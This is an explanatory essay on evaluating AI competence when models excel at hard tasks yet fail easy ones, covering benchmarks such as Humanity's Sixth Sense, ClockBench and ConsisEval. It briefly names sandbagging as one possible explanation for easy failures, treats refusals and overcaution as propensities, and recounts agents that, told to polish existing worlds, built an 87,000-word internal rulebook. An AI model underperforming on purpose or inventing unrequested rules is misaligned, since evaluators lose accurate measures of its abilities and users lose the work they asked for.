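# Judging an AI model's competence when it solves hard problems and fails easy ones

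## Language models that solve hard problems and fail easy ones

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can solve problems that people find hard and fail ones that people find easy. A model may solve a mathematics problem that defeats most experts and then misjudge a photograph that almost any adult would judge correctly. That combination would be very odd in a person, but anyone who tests language models sees it regularly and has to decide what to conclude from it about the model's abilities.

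OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is a good example from 2026. The research group Epoch AI combines results from many tests into one index of capability and computes a separate version for mathematics. Astra scored 170 on the mathematical version, a record according to Lee in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. In October the AI company Elorian published a photograph of a library shelf of bound law journals and asked whether two more white books would fit. They would fit in clearly visible gaps. Astra answered on all three attempts that there was too little space, as did Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Elorian's *Introducing Humanity's Sixth Sense (HSS)* (2026) has five more questions with the same result, including one about which way the wind is blowing a flag.

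The mathematics is a *hard success*, a right answer where most people fail, although strictly the index sums up many hard problems rather than one. The shelf question is an *easy failure*, a wrong answer where most people succeed. It belongs to a set of 522 questions about pictures and video clips that Elorian built with the data company Scale AI. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) reports that twenty people answered the questions and got 93.1% right, which is the evidence that the shelf question is easy. Astra got 53.6%, the best score of 25 models.

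### Items, scores and attempts

An *item* is one question or task in a test. A *benchmark* is a fixed collection of items, with rules for marking the answers, that researchers run many models on to compare them. The *score* is normally the percentage of items that a model gets right, so it depends a good deal on what the marker accepts as right. On Humanity's Sixth Sense, the model answers in its own words, and a second model checks the answer against a list of points that people wrote beforehand and marks it wrong if any point is missing.

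A model's answer also varies from one attempt to the next. Language models write text one small piece at a time. At each step, the model computes a probability for every candidate piece, and the software usually draws one at random according to those probabilities. Two runs on the same question can therefore diverge early and end in different answers, so it makes more sense to ask how likely a model is to answer a question correctly than whether it "can" answer it.

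Suppose a model has a 0.9 chance of doing a task correctly on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. The chance of at least one right answer in four attempts is $1-0.1^4=0.9999$, while the chance of four right answers is $0.9^4\approx 0.66$. The first number is relevant to whether the model can ever do the task, and the second to whether someone can rely on it. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) reports this kind of difference on a set of very easy questions from Google DeepMind. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single attempt but averaged 85.8% when every repeat and every close variant had to be right.

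An ordinary score doesn't show how a model's chance of success varies from item to item. If $p_i$ is the model's chance of getting item $i$ right, the expected score on $n$ items is the average, $(p_1+\dots+p_n)/n$. A score of 50% can mean that the model always gets half the items right and never the other half, or that it has a 50% chance on every item.

### Whoever can do calculus can add

When a person solves a hard problem, we can infer that they can also solve many easier ones. A student who can integrate a function can add, so examiners don't check. This inference is safe for two reasons. Calculus involves a lot of addition, so a student who couldn't add would keep getting the calculus wrong. People also learn things in roughly the same order, so someone who has reached calculus has already learned arithmetic.

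Evaluators would like to use the same shortcut for models because no test covers every task. A driving examiner, who also can't test everything, watches less than an hour of driving and then licenses somebody for decades, assuming that a person who can handle a busy junction can handle an empty road. A benchmark has a few hundred or a few thousand items, and users of a popular model will make requests that resemble none of them. The score is useful to those users only to the extent that success on the benchmark makes success on their requests likely.

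People also infer from failure on easy problems that someone will fail hard ones, so nobody tests the calculus of a person who cannot add. This inference is just as unreliable as the first when a model can solve hard problems and fail easy ones. Safety testers would save a lot of work if they could conclude that a model which fails the simple steps of a cyberattack cannot carry out a sophisticated one, but wrongly concluding this could do much more harm than a mistake in the other direction.

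There is little reason to expect a language model that solves problems people find hard to also solve the ones people find easy. Someone who can do calculus can probably add, because calculus involves addition, but proving a theorem doesn't involve judging the gaps on a bookshelf. People also tend to learn easy things first, whereas a developer trains a model on an enormous body of text in which arithmetic primers and research papers sit side by side. If Astra solved the hard problem, that success still counts, but it leaves doubt about what else Astra will be able to do.

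### Six explanations

Several quite different things can produce a hard success next to an easy failure:

- The model is able to do the easy item and slipped, as a good accountant sometimes mistypes a figure.
- The hard success came from memory, because the problem or a close copy of it was in the training data.
- The two items call on separate abilities, and the model is strong in one and weak in the other.
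- "Hard" and "easy" describe how people find the items, and the model has an order of difficulty of its own.
- The easy item is faulty: the official answer is wrong, or the wording allows more than one answer.
- The model underperformed on purpose, for instance because a low score would serve some aim it has (researchers call this *sandbagging*).

Different explanations for this pattern lead to different conclusions about the model. A slip on an easy problem is only weak evidence against its ability, though it matters to anyone who has to rely on the answer. Memorisation is a strong reason to lower the estimate of its ability, because solving one hard problem is then little evidence that the model can solve the next. A failure on a faulty test question should not count against the model.

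Chance is an unlikely explanation for the failures on the shelf question. Going by their overall scores, Astra, Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash fail a typical item of the set about 46%, 55% and 58% of the time. If those rates applied equally to every item, all three models would fail all three attempts on about two of the 522 items by chance, but Elorian shows six such items. The question itself could be faulty, but that is not very likely either, because the review was strict. Only 522 of the 3,466 questions written survived three rounds of review, and the reviewers rejected any question whose answer they could not all agree on.

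Separate abilities look like the better explanation here. Guo and colleagues sorted 8,573 failed first attempts by cause. In 53%, the model had misperceived something visible, such as an object's size or orientation. In 41%, it had failed to infer something that the picture implied but did not show. Only 5% were errors of logic from facts that the model had got right, and mathematical training presumably helps most with logic. When five or more models missed a question, typically 80% of them did so for the same reason, which suggests that current models share a weakness. Deliberate underperformance is hard to rule out from answers alone, but here models from three companies would have had to choose to fail the same harmless question about books.

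### The word "jagged"

The observation is older than language models. In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec remarked that computers could fairly easily reach an adult's level at draughts or on intelligence tests, but could not match a one-year-old's perception and mobility. This became known as Moravec's paradox. He argued that seeing and moving feel effortless to people because evolution has worked on them for hundreds of millions of years, whereas abstract reasoning is recent and feels hard. On that view, the human sense of what is difficult is a poor guide to what is difficult for a machine, and a model could break records in mathematics yet fail to see a gap on a shelf.

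The word "jagged" comes from *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2023), by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues. They gave 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group realistic office tasks and let some of the consultants use OpenAI's GPT-4. Across eighteen tasks that suited the model, consultants with GPT-4 finished about 12% more tasks, worked about 25% faster and produced clearly better work. On another task, which the researchers chose because GPT-4 would get it wrong, consultants with the model were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer than those without it. The frontier is the line between the two kinds of task, and it is jagged because tasks that seem equally hard to people can fall on opposite sides of it. The original idea concerned people who worked with a model and could not see where that line ran.

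VentureBeat's *Frontier models are failing one in three production attempts* credits the term to Ethan Mollick, a Wharton School professor who co-wrote the 2023 paper and did a lot to spread the phrase. In 2024 Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, applied the adjective to models rather than the frontier, writing of "jagged intelligence". One of his examples was that models able to solve complicated mathematics answered that 9.11 is bigger than 9.9. He contrasted this with people, whose abilities mostly grow together from childhood. *Jaggedness* now commonly means the unevenness of a model's strengths and weaknesses compared with a person's, and researchers have tried to measure it with an index.

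### Simple errors in late 2026

Karpathy's examples date quickly, and Mollick thinks that simple errors are more or less on their way out. In April 2025, in a passage that Willison (2025) quotes, he described the best models of the day as a "Jagged AGI", superhuman in some areas and unreliable enough in others that it took human expertise to find out which was which. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, which Mollick later defined as an AI that matches most human experts at most intellectual work one can do on a computer.) Nineteen months later, in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) judged that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 almost meets this definition and that the remaining jaggedness is "no longer about simple errors or hallucinations".

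Mollick's evidence is a series of large tasks. From one instruction, Fable 5.2 turned a small USB keyboard with light-up keys into a games console and wrote six games for it, although he knew of no public instructions for this. It also wrote a business plan that would have impressed him had it come from a team of MBA students. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, adds two open problems in theoretical physics to the model's successes. The weaknesses that Mollick found were in taste and judgement. When he asked for a website that recreates a famously demanding literature course taught by the poet W. H. Auden, the first version was accurate but dull, and the next was a children's game with bells to ring. The model also wrote confident readings of poems without considering what Auden had said about them. It fixed each fault within minutes once Mollick pointed it out, but had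 noticed none of them itself.

A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *沃顿教授一句“打磨”，Claude反手给自己写了8.7万词规章* (2026), describes another of Mollick's experiments. Fable 5.2 and a team of AI agents built 328 three-dimensional worlds in two days. Mollick told Fable 5.2 to stop making new worlds and polish the existing ones. Some days later, he discovered that the agents had set up an internal bureaucracy with an 87,000-word rulebook.

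This is one experienced user's account and includes no counts. Mollick admits that he sometimes cannot tell whether the model is weak at a task or he failed to say what he wanted. His account is also almost entirely about text and code. For pictures, the best-known example is the clock.

To read an analogue clock, one has to tell the hands apart, judge where each is pointing and convert the two positions into a time, so a mistake in the first step carries through to the answer. A benchmark called ClockBench tests this with 180 clock designs and 720 questions. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey of the field, gives the best result as of March 2026 as 50.6%, from OpenAI's GPT-5.4 High, against 90.1% for people. When people were wrong, their median error was three minutes, while the models' median errors ranged from about one hour to three hours. The report compares this with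 a gold medal at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, and many people have since repeated the comparison. But the medal went to a different model, Google's Gemini Deep Think, so the comparison is weaker evidence than it looks that a single model can excel at hard mathematics and still fail to read clocks.

The figure is also out of date. The best model scored 13.3% on ClockBench when the benchmark appeared in September 2025 (The Decoder, *Even the best AI models can't reliably read the clock*). A year later, GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 66.7% at its maximum setting, compared with 90.7% for people, according to Illingworth (2026) in *AI Has No Idea What Your Week Costs*. At that rate, this well-known failure on an easy task may soon disappear.

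It is less clear whether the underlying weakness is going away as quickly. Illingworth attributes the rise to the benchmark itself, because a clock face has a right answer and anyone can produce as many labelled examples as they like. There is some evidence that this kind of training generalizes poorly. Stanford HAI describes an experiment in which researchers trained models further on 5,000 artificial clock images. The models improved on familiar styles of clock but still made mistakes on real photographs and on dials with distorted shapes or thinner hands.

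GPT-5.6 Sol read two thirds of the clocks correctly but got 30.0% of the questions right on Humanity's Sixth Sense, a test people find about as easy. It used the same maximum setting for both. The tests differ in other ways, so the gap does not prove that anyone trained the model specifically to read clocks. But an evaluator who had followed only the clock scores would have badly overestimated how well it would do with ordinary photographs.

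## Competence and performance: what a success and a failure each show

When GPT-5.6 Sol gets a question about a photograph wrong, it may be unable to judge such photographs, or it may have the ability but have made a mistake for another reason. *Competence* is what a system is able to do, and *performance* is what it does on a given occasion. The linguist Noam Chomsky drew the distinction in *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965), where competence meant a speaker's knowledge of a language and performance meant the actual use of it. People who know English grammar well still occasionally say "I swimmed yesterday" or lose track of a sentence with too many nested clauses, because their memory and attention are limited.

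Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, applied the distinction to machines. He gave the example of machines that easily solve university mathematics but can get 1+1+1+1+1+1+1 wrong. He argued that such a failure is weak evidence of missing competence until the tester has removed obstacles unrelated to competence.

Psychologists already try to separate competence from performance in infants and animals. Babies drop their toys as if they didn't know that things fall, but they also have poor control of their hands. So researchers showed them puppet shows, and the babies stared longer at objects that floated without support, apparently because they expected the objects to fall. A chimpanzee might likewise fail to speak only because it has the wrong vocal tract. Researchers therefore raised a chimpanzee called Nim Chimpsky among people and taught him American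 Sign Language. He learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar, which made it much more reasonable to conclude that chimpanzees lack the competence for language.

### Obstacles for a language model

Chomsky defines competence in terms of knowledge, and it is debatable whether a language model knows anything. In *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) instead define competence as a system's computational capacity to meet some standard of success under ideal conditions, and performance as how close its behaviour comes to that standard. They describe several obstacles that can keep a competent model from succeeding.

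The form of a question can cause a model to fail. Hu and Frank (2024) tested whether models prefer "every child has studied" to "every child have studied". They asked the models which sentence was better and also compared the probabilities the models gave to the two sentences. The probabilities often showed better grammar than the answers did. Answering a question about grammar is an extra task, which a model can fail even if it follows the grammar.

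A model may also fail a problem because it was allowed too few intermediate steps. Many models write out such steps before they answer, and the same model can solve the problem when allowed more. Memorised answers can also cause failures. In experiments on simple arithmetic, researchers found networks that had learned a general method but still gave wrong answers, because answers memorised earlier in training interfered with it.

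These obstacles can reverse the result of a comparison between models and people. One study found that people were better than models at matching verbs to their subjects in deeply nested sentences, but only the people had received instructions, training and feedback. When Lampinen (2023) put a few worked examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better.

### What it means to have a capability

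"Ideal conditions" is still too vague for an evaluator to test. In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, the philosophers Harding and Sharadin (2024) propose roughly that a model can do something if it would reliably succeed when it tried. More exactly, a model can do a task if there are some background conditions, such as a prompt and a way of choosing the output, under which outputs best explained as aimed at the task reliably succeed across many questions.

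"Trying" can be defined by behaviour, so that a model needs no intentions to try. An output counts as an attempt if it changes when the substance of the question changes and stays the same when only the wording does. Suppose a model answers 57 to "What is 23 + 34?". If it is adding, it will give a different answer to 24 + 34 and the same answer to "the sum of 23 and 34". A model told to answer 57 to every question will also get 23 + 34 right, but it will answer 57 to 24 + 34 as well, which shows that it was not adding.

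Suppose a model finds the bug in three out of ten short programs. On this account, the evaluator must first check whether the seven failures were attempts. If the model refused those seven, or summarised the programs instead of looking for the bugs, they do not count. That leaves three successes in three attempts, which suggests that the model can find bugs, although a model with an even chance on each attempt would do as well one time in eight.

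If all ten were real attempts, the model is not reliable under these conditions, and the evaluator should try other conditions. If a better prompt brings it to nine out of ten, it already had the capability. If nothing helps, Harding and Sharadin's account implies that the model lacks a general ability to find bugs, even though it found three. The reliability required depends on the task, and they accept that for some harmful capabilities a single success in any situation may be worrying.

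Harding and Sharadin's test of trying has a weakness when applied to easy failures. If a model's answer changes whenever the question's wording does, then by their definition the model has not tried, and the evaluator discards the answer. But erratic answers are often wrong, so discarding them makes the model look more reliable than it is. Harding and Sharadin do advise caution about a model that tries on only a narrow range of questions, and they admit that it can be hard to tell whether a change to a question is relevant.

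### Whether a success counts for more than a failure

On this definition, a single set of conditions is enough to show that a model has a capability, whereas to show that it lacks one an evaluator would have to rule out every set. It is tempting to go further and say that a success proves an ability while a failure proves very little. The argument runs like this:

1. A model without the ability would very rarely get a hard question right.
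2. A model with the ability may still get it wrong, because of the question's form, too little room to work or a refusal.
3. So a success is strong evidence of the ability, and a failure is weak evidence against it.
4. So evaluators should judge a model by its best performance.

Whether step 3 follows depends on the chance $s$ that a model with the ability gets the item right and the chance $g$ that a model without it does. By Bayes' rule, a success multiplies the odds that the model has the ability by $s/g$, and a failure multiplies them by $(1-s)/(1-g)$.

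For a hard proof, $s$ might be 0.3 and $g$ 0.01. A success then multiplies the odds by 30, while a failure multiplies them by about 0.7. If the attempts are independent, about ten failures cancel one success. For an easy question with four possible answers, $s$ might be 0.95 and $g$ 0.25. A success then multiplies the odds by 3.8 and a failure divides them by 15, so one failure slightly outweighs two successes.

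The argument therefore works for hard items, but it fails for easy ones if a competent model would nearly always get them right. People with the ability nearly always do, but this is less clear for a model, because an obstacle unrelated to the ability might lower $s$ to 0.5. A failure would then multiply the odds of competence by only about 0.67, which makes it weak evidence. Much of the disagreement about easy failures is about how large $s$ is.

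The argument also applies only to the ability that an item tests, so GPT-6 Astra's record in mathematics is no reason to dismiss its mistake about the library shelf as a slip.

The first premise fails when there is another way to get the right answer. Harding and Sharadin describe an experiment on BERT, an early language model that did well on a test of whether one sentence follows from another. McCoy and colleagues (2019) found that much of its success came from shortcuts, such as outputting "yes" when the two sentences shared enough words. It did much worse on examples where the shortcuts gave the wrong answer. Models can also succeed from memory, and even a program that printed random words would very occasionally print a correct proof. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) rejects both halves of the slogan, holding that one success does not establish a capacity, nor does one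 failure rule it out.

Step 4 has a different problem, which is that some abilities consist in being reliable. A pilot who lands safely nine times out of ten is not competent to fly passengers, and the failed landing is direct evidence of that. Judging a model by its best performance makes sense if someone can check its answers and keep the good one, or if the aim is to find out what a malicious user could get from it. It makes much less sense for a model that does accounting unsupervised.

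### Potemkin understanding

Even reliable success on a test may not show the same competence in a model as it would in a person. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) point out that an exam can cover only a tiny part of a subject. Exams still work for people because people misunderstand things in a few predictable ways. Someone who thinks a haiku's lines have five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a few well-chosen questions are enough to expose the mistake.

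They make this precise by treating an understanding of a concept as a function $f$ that marks every possible example or definition as valid (1) or invalid (0). The correct function is $f^*$, and $F_h$ is the set of functions that people might have in their heads. A *keystone* is a minimal set of questions $S$ such that any function in $F_h$ that agrees with $f^*$ on all of $S$ must be $f^*$ itself. A person who answers all of $S$ correctly has therefore understood the concept.

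A model might have a function outside $F_h$ that agrees with $f^*$ on every question in $S$ but gives wrong answers elsewhere. Mancoridis and colleagues call this *Potemkin understanding*. They conclude that a test made for people is valid for a model only if the model's misunderstandings resemble human ones. They accept that a model that scores 95% on an exam should score about 95% on new questions of the same kind. But unless its misunderstandings resemble human ones, we can't infer from the score that it can do the other things a person with that score could do.

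To see whether this happens, the researchers asked seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The definitions were right 94.2% of the time. The models then had to use the concepts they had defined correctly. They got about 40% wrong when writing an example to meet set requirements, and about 40% wrong when editing one. When judging whether something was an example, they got about 28% wrong, compared with 50% for guessing. (The paper reports this as 0.55, on a scale where 1 means guessing.) In one case, GPT-4o explained an ABAB rhyme scheme correctly, wrote a poem whose lines did not rhyme and then, when asked, recognised that they did not.

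The researchers also had each model write either an example or a deliberate non-example of a concept, then asked it separately which one it had written. Overall, the models contradicted themselves about 11% of the time. A model with a wrong but consistent idea of the concept would have agreed with itself, so some of the failures came from inconsistency. The contradiction rate was 32% for GPT-4o but under 2% for o3-mini, which OpenAI had trained to reason step by step before answering.

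A critical post on the forum LessWrong, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, objects that students also memorise definitions they can't apply, and that the experiment had no human comparison group. It also says the scaling inflates the error rates. That is fair for the classification figure, but the post also halves the writing and editing figures, which the paper had not doubled, and so gets 20% instead of 40%. The post concedes that people would probably make fewer errors than even its lower figures suggest.

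The biggest problem is the lack of a human comparison group. Many people can define a Shakespearean sonnet but cannot write a line of iambic pentameter, so a definition alone is a poor keystone even for people. Mancoridis and colleagues give examples of failures that they think no person who understood the concept would make, but they did not measure this. They also tried a stricter keystone, which required several correct classifications as well as the definition, but it predicted later success only modestly better than the definition alone.

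These objections do not refute the logical point, because a model may misunderstand concepts in ways that humans do not. The experiment shows that a good definition was weak evidence that these models could use a concept. Its error rates were measured on models that are now well out of date.

### What people infer from one answer

A year earlier, two of the same researchers had studied the inferences people actually make about models. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) asked people how likely a language model was to answer one question correctly, then showed them how it had answered another and let them revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 of these judgements, on questions from 79 tasks.

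For most random pairs of questions, people did not change their minds. When they did, it was more often because of a failure. The researchers trained a small model to predict people's reactions, and its average predicted chance of a revision was 46% after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one. It also predicted that a wrong answer to a basic question about colour would make people doubt the AI on complex chemistry, while a right answer would change little. Giving failures more weight is a sensible way to judge a person, but it reverses the rule that successes count for more than failures.

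Vafa and colleagues then checked these predicted beliefs against the real answers of eight models. For a user who relies on a model whenever it seems more likely right than wrong, GPT-4 matched expectations best, with a score of 0.569 out of 1. For a user who wants to be 99% sure, it came last, at 0.379, against 0.392 for the far smaller Alpaca. The gap is small, but a plausible explanation is that GPT-4's good answers led people to trust it on questions it then got wrong. Another model, Llama-2 70B, calculated an economic quantity correctly but failed a basic arithmetic problem.

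A more capable model can therefore be worse in practice. The researchers imagine one model that can do only arithmetic, and another that can also do multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus, which is simpler. People who see the second model do multivariable calculus will give it all their mathematics, including the part it can't do. They will give the first model only arithmetic, so the second will make more mistakes.

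The eight models and their ranking are now outdated. The later Potemkin paper examined whether such inferences are justified at all. Mercier (2026) has since found that people predict another person's arithmetic accurately, in line with a rational calculation. People seem to be good at judging one another's competence, but they make mistakes when they apply the same habits to a model.

### Failures that come from a disposition

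A model can fail because it lacks an ability or because some obstacle gets in its way. It can also fail because of how it tends to behave, which Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) call a *propensity* in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*. Their example is a choice between 10 dollars for certain, a 50% chance of 30 dollars and a 1% chance of 500 dollars. On average, these are worth 10, 15 and 5 dollars, so the 30-dollar gamble is the best choice. An overcautious model takes the 10 dollars and a reckless one goes for the 500, even if both can calculate these averages.

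More ability should never make success less likely, but a propensity can be too strong as well as too weak. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues therefore give each item a band of suitable levels, from $b_l$ to $b_u$. If $\theta$ is the strength of the model's propensity, its chance of success is

$$P = A\,\sigma(a(\theta-b_l))\,\sigma(a(b_u-\theta)),$$

where $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1, $a$ sets how sharp the edges of the band are, and $A$ scales the peak to 1. The chance of success is about one half at either edge of the band and falls towards zero outside it. In the example, the band for aversion to risk runs from −3 to 1, so a model has to be extremely reckless to fail on one side but only slightly too cautious to fail on the other.

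They tested this on four propensities: favouring red over blue, avoiding risk, seeking company and giving opinions on things one knows nothing about. They kept the questions easy, so that a lack of ability would rarely explain a wrong answer, and pushed models from six families towards one extreme or the other. A model's propensity, estimated from one set of questions, predicted its behaviour on new tasks. Propensities and abilities together predicted success better than either did alone.

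This suggests a way to tell the two kinds of failure apart. If telling a model to take more risks is enough to make it choose the 30-dollar gamble, it was probably too cautious before, whereas a model that cannot compare the gambles will keep choosing badly. But the researchers created the propensities themselves, so the results don't show how many failures in ordinary use come from propensities.

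Refusals are the most familiar case. Harding and Sharadin would say that a model that refuses has not tried, so the refusal does not count against its ability. They also think that training on human feedback mostly makes a model less likely to attempt harmful tasks, rather than less able to do them. If they are right, refusals are poor evidence that a model could not do harm.

### Are critics judging models by human standards?

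In Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell calls AI an "alien intelligence" that works by non-human mechanisms, and argues that we lack adequate methods for measuring it. She wants to adapt the methods psychologists use to study babies and animals. As a warning, she cites Clever Hans, a horse in the early 1900s that seemed to do arithmetic, tapping out answers with a hoof, until a psychologist found that it was picking up unintended cues from the people around it.

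Millière and Rathkopf also want careful experiments, but they think researchers readily point out that a success might not show competence and seldom point out that a failure might not show incompetence. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) adds that critics may expect near-perfect grammar from a model while excusing people's slips as performance errors. According to Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues argue in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (2026) that a comparison free of such biases shows that current systems are generally intelligent.

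Webb and colleagues (2023) found that language models matched or beat the average person at puzzles such as "ABC becomes ABE, so what does MNO become?". Lewis and Mitchell (2024) found that the models did worse when the alphabet was shuffled, and concluded that the models have no general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that a shuffled alphabet requires a model to count letter positions, which models do badly without a tool such as code they can run. Millière and Rathkopf take this reply seriously, because a failure caused by poor counting would be little evidence about a model's ability to reason by analogy.

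Millière and Rathkopf are right that one failure under one set of conditions proves little. But a defender who keeps suggesting new obstacles can protect a model from any evidence. Gilestro, in *The Mimicry Trap*, asks sceptics to specify in advance what a system would have to do to change their minds. It seems fair to ask a model's defenders, likewise, to name the obstacle and predict what will happen once it is removed. Webb and colleagues' reply meets this standard, because one can give the model a counting tool and see whether it then solves the puzzles. If it still failed, its position would be more like Nim Chimpsky's. If it succeeded, anyone using it for such puzzles would still have to supply the tool.

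## Difficulty: easy for people and easy for models

A single failure counts heavily against a model only if competent solvers nearly always get the item right, which is roughly what people mean by an easy item. But "easier" has at least three meanings:

- *Human difficulty*: people fail the item less often.
- *Machine difficulty*: a population of models fails the item less often.
- *Subset difficulty*: the steps and knowledge that the item requires are only a part of what the harder item requires.

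The order of difficulty can differ between people and models. Judging whether a book fits on a shelf is easy for people and hard for models, while many questions from medical licensing exams are the other way round. Subset difficulty, however, does not depend on who is answering. Suppose John has two houses with three bedrooms each, and every bedroom has two windows. A solver normally counts the bedrooms before the windows, so counting the bedrooms is easier for any solver.

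Most discussions of models that solve hard problems and fail easy ones rank difficulty by what people find hard. If problems rank differently for models, the pattern is puzzling partly because "hard" and "easy" describe difficulty for people.

### Difficulty for people

The natural measure of how hard an item is for people is the share who get it wrong. Researchers often don't have that figure and rely on someone's judgement, which can be wrong. Kelly and colleagues started with 315 elementary questions that had all passed a review for being easy to solve with common sense or perception. Four people then tried each question, and the researchers discarded the 64 that fewer than three of them answered correctly.

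The best-known study of how models perform as tasks get harder for people is *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024). The researchers tested 32 models that OpenAI, Meta and the BigScience project released between 2020 and 2023. They used five benchmarks: addition, anagrams, questions about cities, science questions, and practical tasks such as reformatting a list. They put every item to the models in 15 wordings and collected about 4.2 million answers.

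For most of the benchmarks, they estimated difficulty from a feature of the item, such as the number of carries in a sum or the number of letters in an anagram. They then asked people how likely others were to fail, and used the replies to convert each feature to a scale from 0 to 100. The sum 24427 + 7120 scores 35, which means that people expect about 35% of others to get it wrong.

All the models tended to get fewer items right as the difficulty for people rose. But they almost never had a range of easy items on which they made no mistakes. The one clear exception was GPT-4 on science questions, where it was almost perfect up to medium difficulty. No LLaMA model reached 60% correct on even the easiest items of any benchmark. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 mainly on items of medium or high difficulty, and still failed some very simple ones.

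Zhou and colleagues summarised this as *difficulty concordance*, the degree to which a model's errors concentrate on the items that people find hard. A model has perfect concordance if it gets everything right up to some level of difficulty and everything wrong beyond it. If its success rate instead falls along an S-shaped curve as difficulty rises, concordance is the curve's steepest slope.

This is different from a correlation. Imagine five levels of difficulty, from easiest to hardest, on which model A scores 100%, 100%, 100%, 0% and 0%, and model B scores 70%, 65%, 60%, 55% and 50%. Both average 60%. Model B's success correlates more strongly with difficulty (−1, against −0.87 for model A), but only model A has a range in which a user can rely on it. In the study, models that developers had tuned with instructions or human feedback got more items right than the raw models but had lower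 concordance.

The researchers suggest that developers were aiming for high benchmark scores, which a model can reach without getting all the easy items right. Larger collections of training text may also contain more difficult examples. The researchers also found that people checking the models' answers often accepted wrong ones, except on easy sums and many of the anagrams.

One weakness of the scale is that it records how difficult people expect questions to be rather than how often they fail them. The easiest items in a benchmark also need not be very easy. People gave a difficulty of 92 to the question of which city within 27 km of Toronto has the most inhabitants, and Zhou and colleagues accept that the values are high for some benchmarks. Part of the "easy region" may therefore be missing because the benchmark had few easy questions.

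### What later models do

None of those 32 models was trained to reason at length before answering, and such reasoning makes a large difference. *KCSAT-ML* (Park, Kim and Kim, 2026) collects 339 mathematics problems from South Korea's university entrance exam, with official error rates for the roughly half a million students who sat it each year. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 solved 8.8% of the problems when it had to answer at once and 93.2% when it could reason first. Google's Gemini 3 Pro solved 99.4%, all but two.

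How hard a problem is for people predicts these results only weakly. Park and colleagues averaged accuracy over many models for each problem and checked how well the students' error rate predicted it. The error rate explained 27% of the variation when the models answered immediately and 18% when they reasoned. The number of points the examiners had given each problem explained less, 15% and 5%. These figures are partly low because models that solve nearly every problem leave little variation to explain.

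They also scored whether the mistakes a model still made after extra reasoning were on the problems that students found hard. Two models with almost the same accuracy could have nearly opposite scores, because one failed mostly where students failed while the other solved the hardest problems and missed ones that most students got right. Reasoning sometimes caused such misses by leading a model to abandon a correct answer to an easier problem.

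The human order of difficulty matches the models' order even less closely in two other comparisons. *Measuring the Partial-Credit Gap* (2026) ranks eighteen Vietnamese school-leaving exams by students' average marks and by models' marks. Mathematics was the hardest for students, who averaged 4.78 out of 10, but the model Qwen3.5-27B got full marks on it. The rank correlation between its marks and the students' was 0.04, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. For five closed models, the correlations ranged from −0.14 to 0.22. Eighteen exams are too few to rule out a modest correlation, and comparing whole subjects gives little evidence about the order of items within one.

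Helzerman, Wilson and McLeman (2026), in *How Hard is Math?*, compared people and models within one subject, using 360 problems from the Putnam, a mathematics competition for American and Canadian undergraduates. Experts had rated the problems at three levels of difficulty. Contestants' scores followed the ratings closely, with a correlation of magnitude 0.80, but the accuracy of six models was about the same at all three levels. The models were small or old, such as GPT-4o-mini, so the results are evidence about whether the same problems are hard for people and models, not about what current models can solve.

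The best evidence on how current models handle easy questions comes from Kelly and colleagues. Their final benchmark has 136 questions and three close variants of each. People got 90.8% of the 136 right, typically in about a minute. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single attempt, so they now do better than people on questions chosen for being easy. But they are still not free of errors even on these easy questions. Their chance of getting all sixteen attempts right, four at each version of a question, ranged from 80.5% to 92.4%. The people answered each question once, so nobody knows how they would have done on sixteen attempts.

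Across the 18 models that Kelly and colleagues tested, 73% of the wrong answers were in visual perception, where extra reasoning helped much less than it did on text. Models tended to do worse in the categories where people did better (the correlation between human and model accuracy was −0.64). This correlation may partly reflect how the researchers selected questions. They kept only those that at least one model had failed and at least three of four people had solved, which over-represents cases where people and models disagree.

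### When one question contains the other

A question that people find easy may not be easy for a model. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tried to rule this out in *Can Large Language Models Always Solve Easy Problems* by pairing questions so that the easy one needs only some of the steps or knowledge that the hard one needs. The question about John's bedrooms and windows is one of their examples.

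The ConsisEval benchmark has 732 pairs of easy and hard questions: 298 in mathematics, 164 in programming and 270 in following instructions. The easy questions come from public benchmarks. GPT-4 wrote several harder versions of each, and human annotators picked the best one and corrected it where necessary.

The *consistency score* is the chance that a model answers the easy question of a pair correctly, given that it has answered the hard one correctly. Let $P(a_i)$ be its chance on the easy question of pair $i$ and $P(b_i)$ its chance on the hard one. Separate attempts are independent, so the chance of getting both right is $P(a_i)P(b_i)$. Adding this up over all pairs and dividing by the total for the hard questions gives

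$$CS=\frac{\sum_i P(a_i)P(b_i)}{\sum_i P(b_i)}.$$

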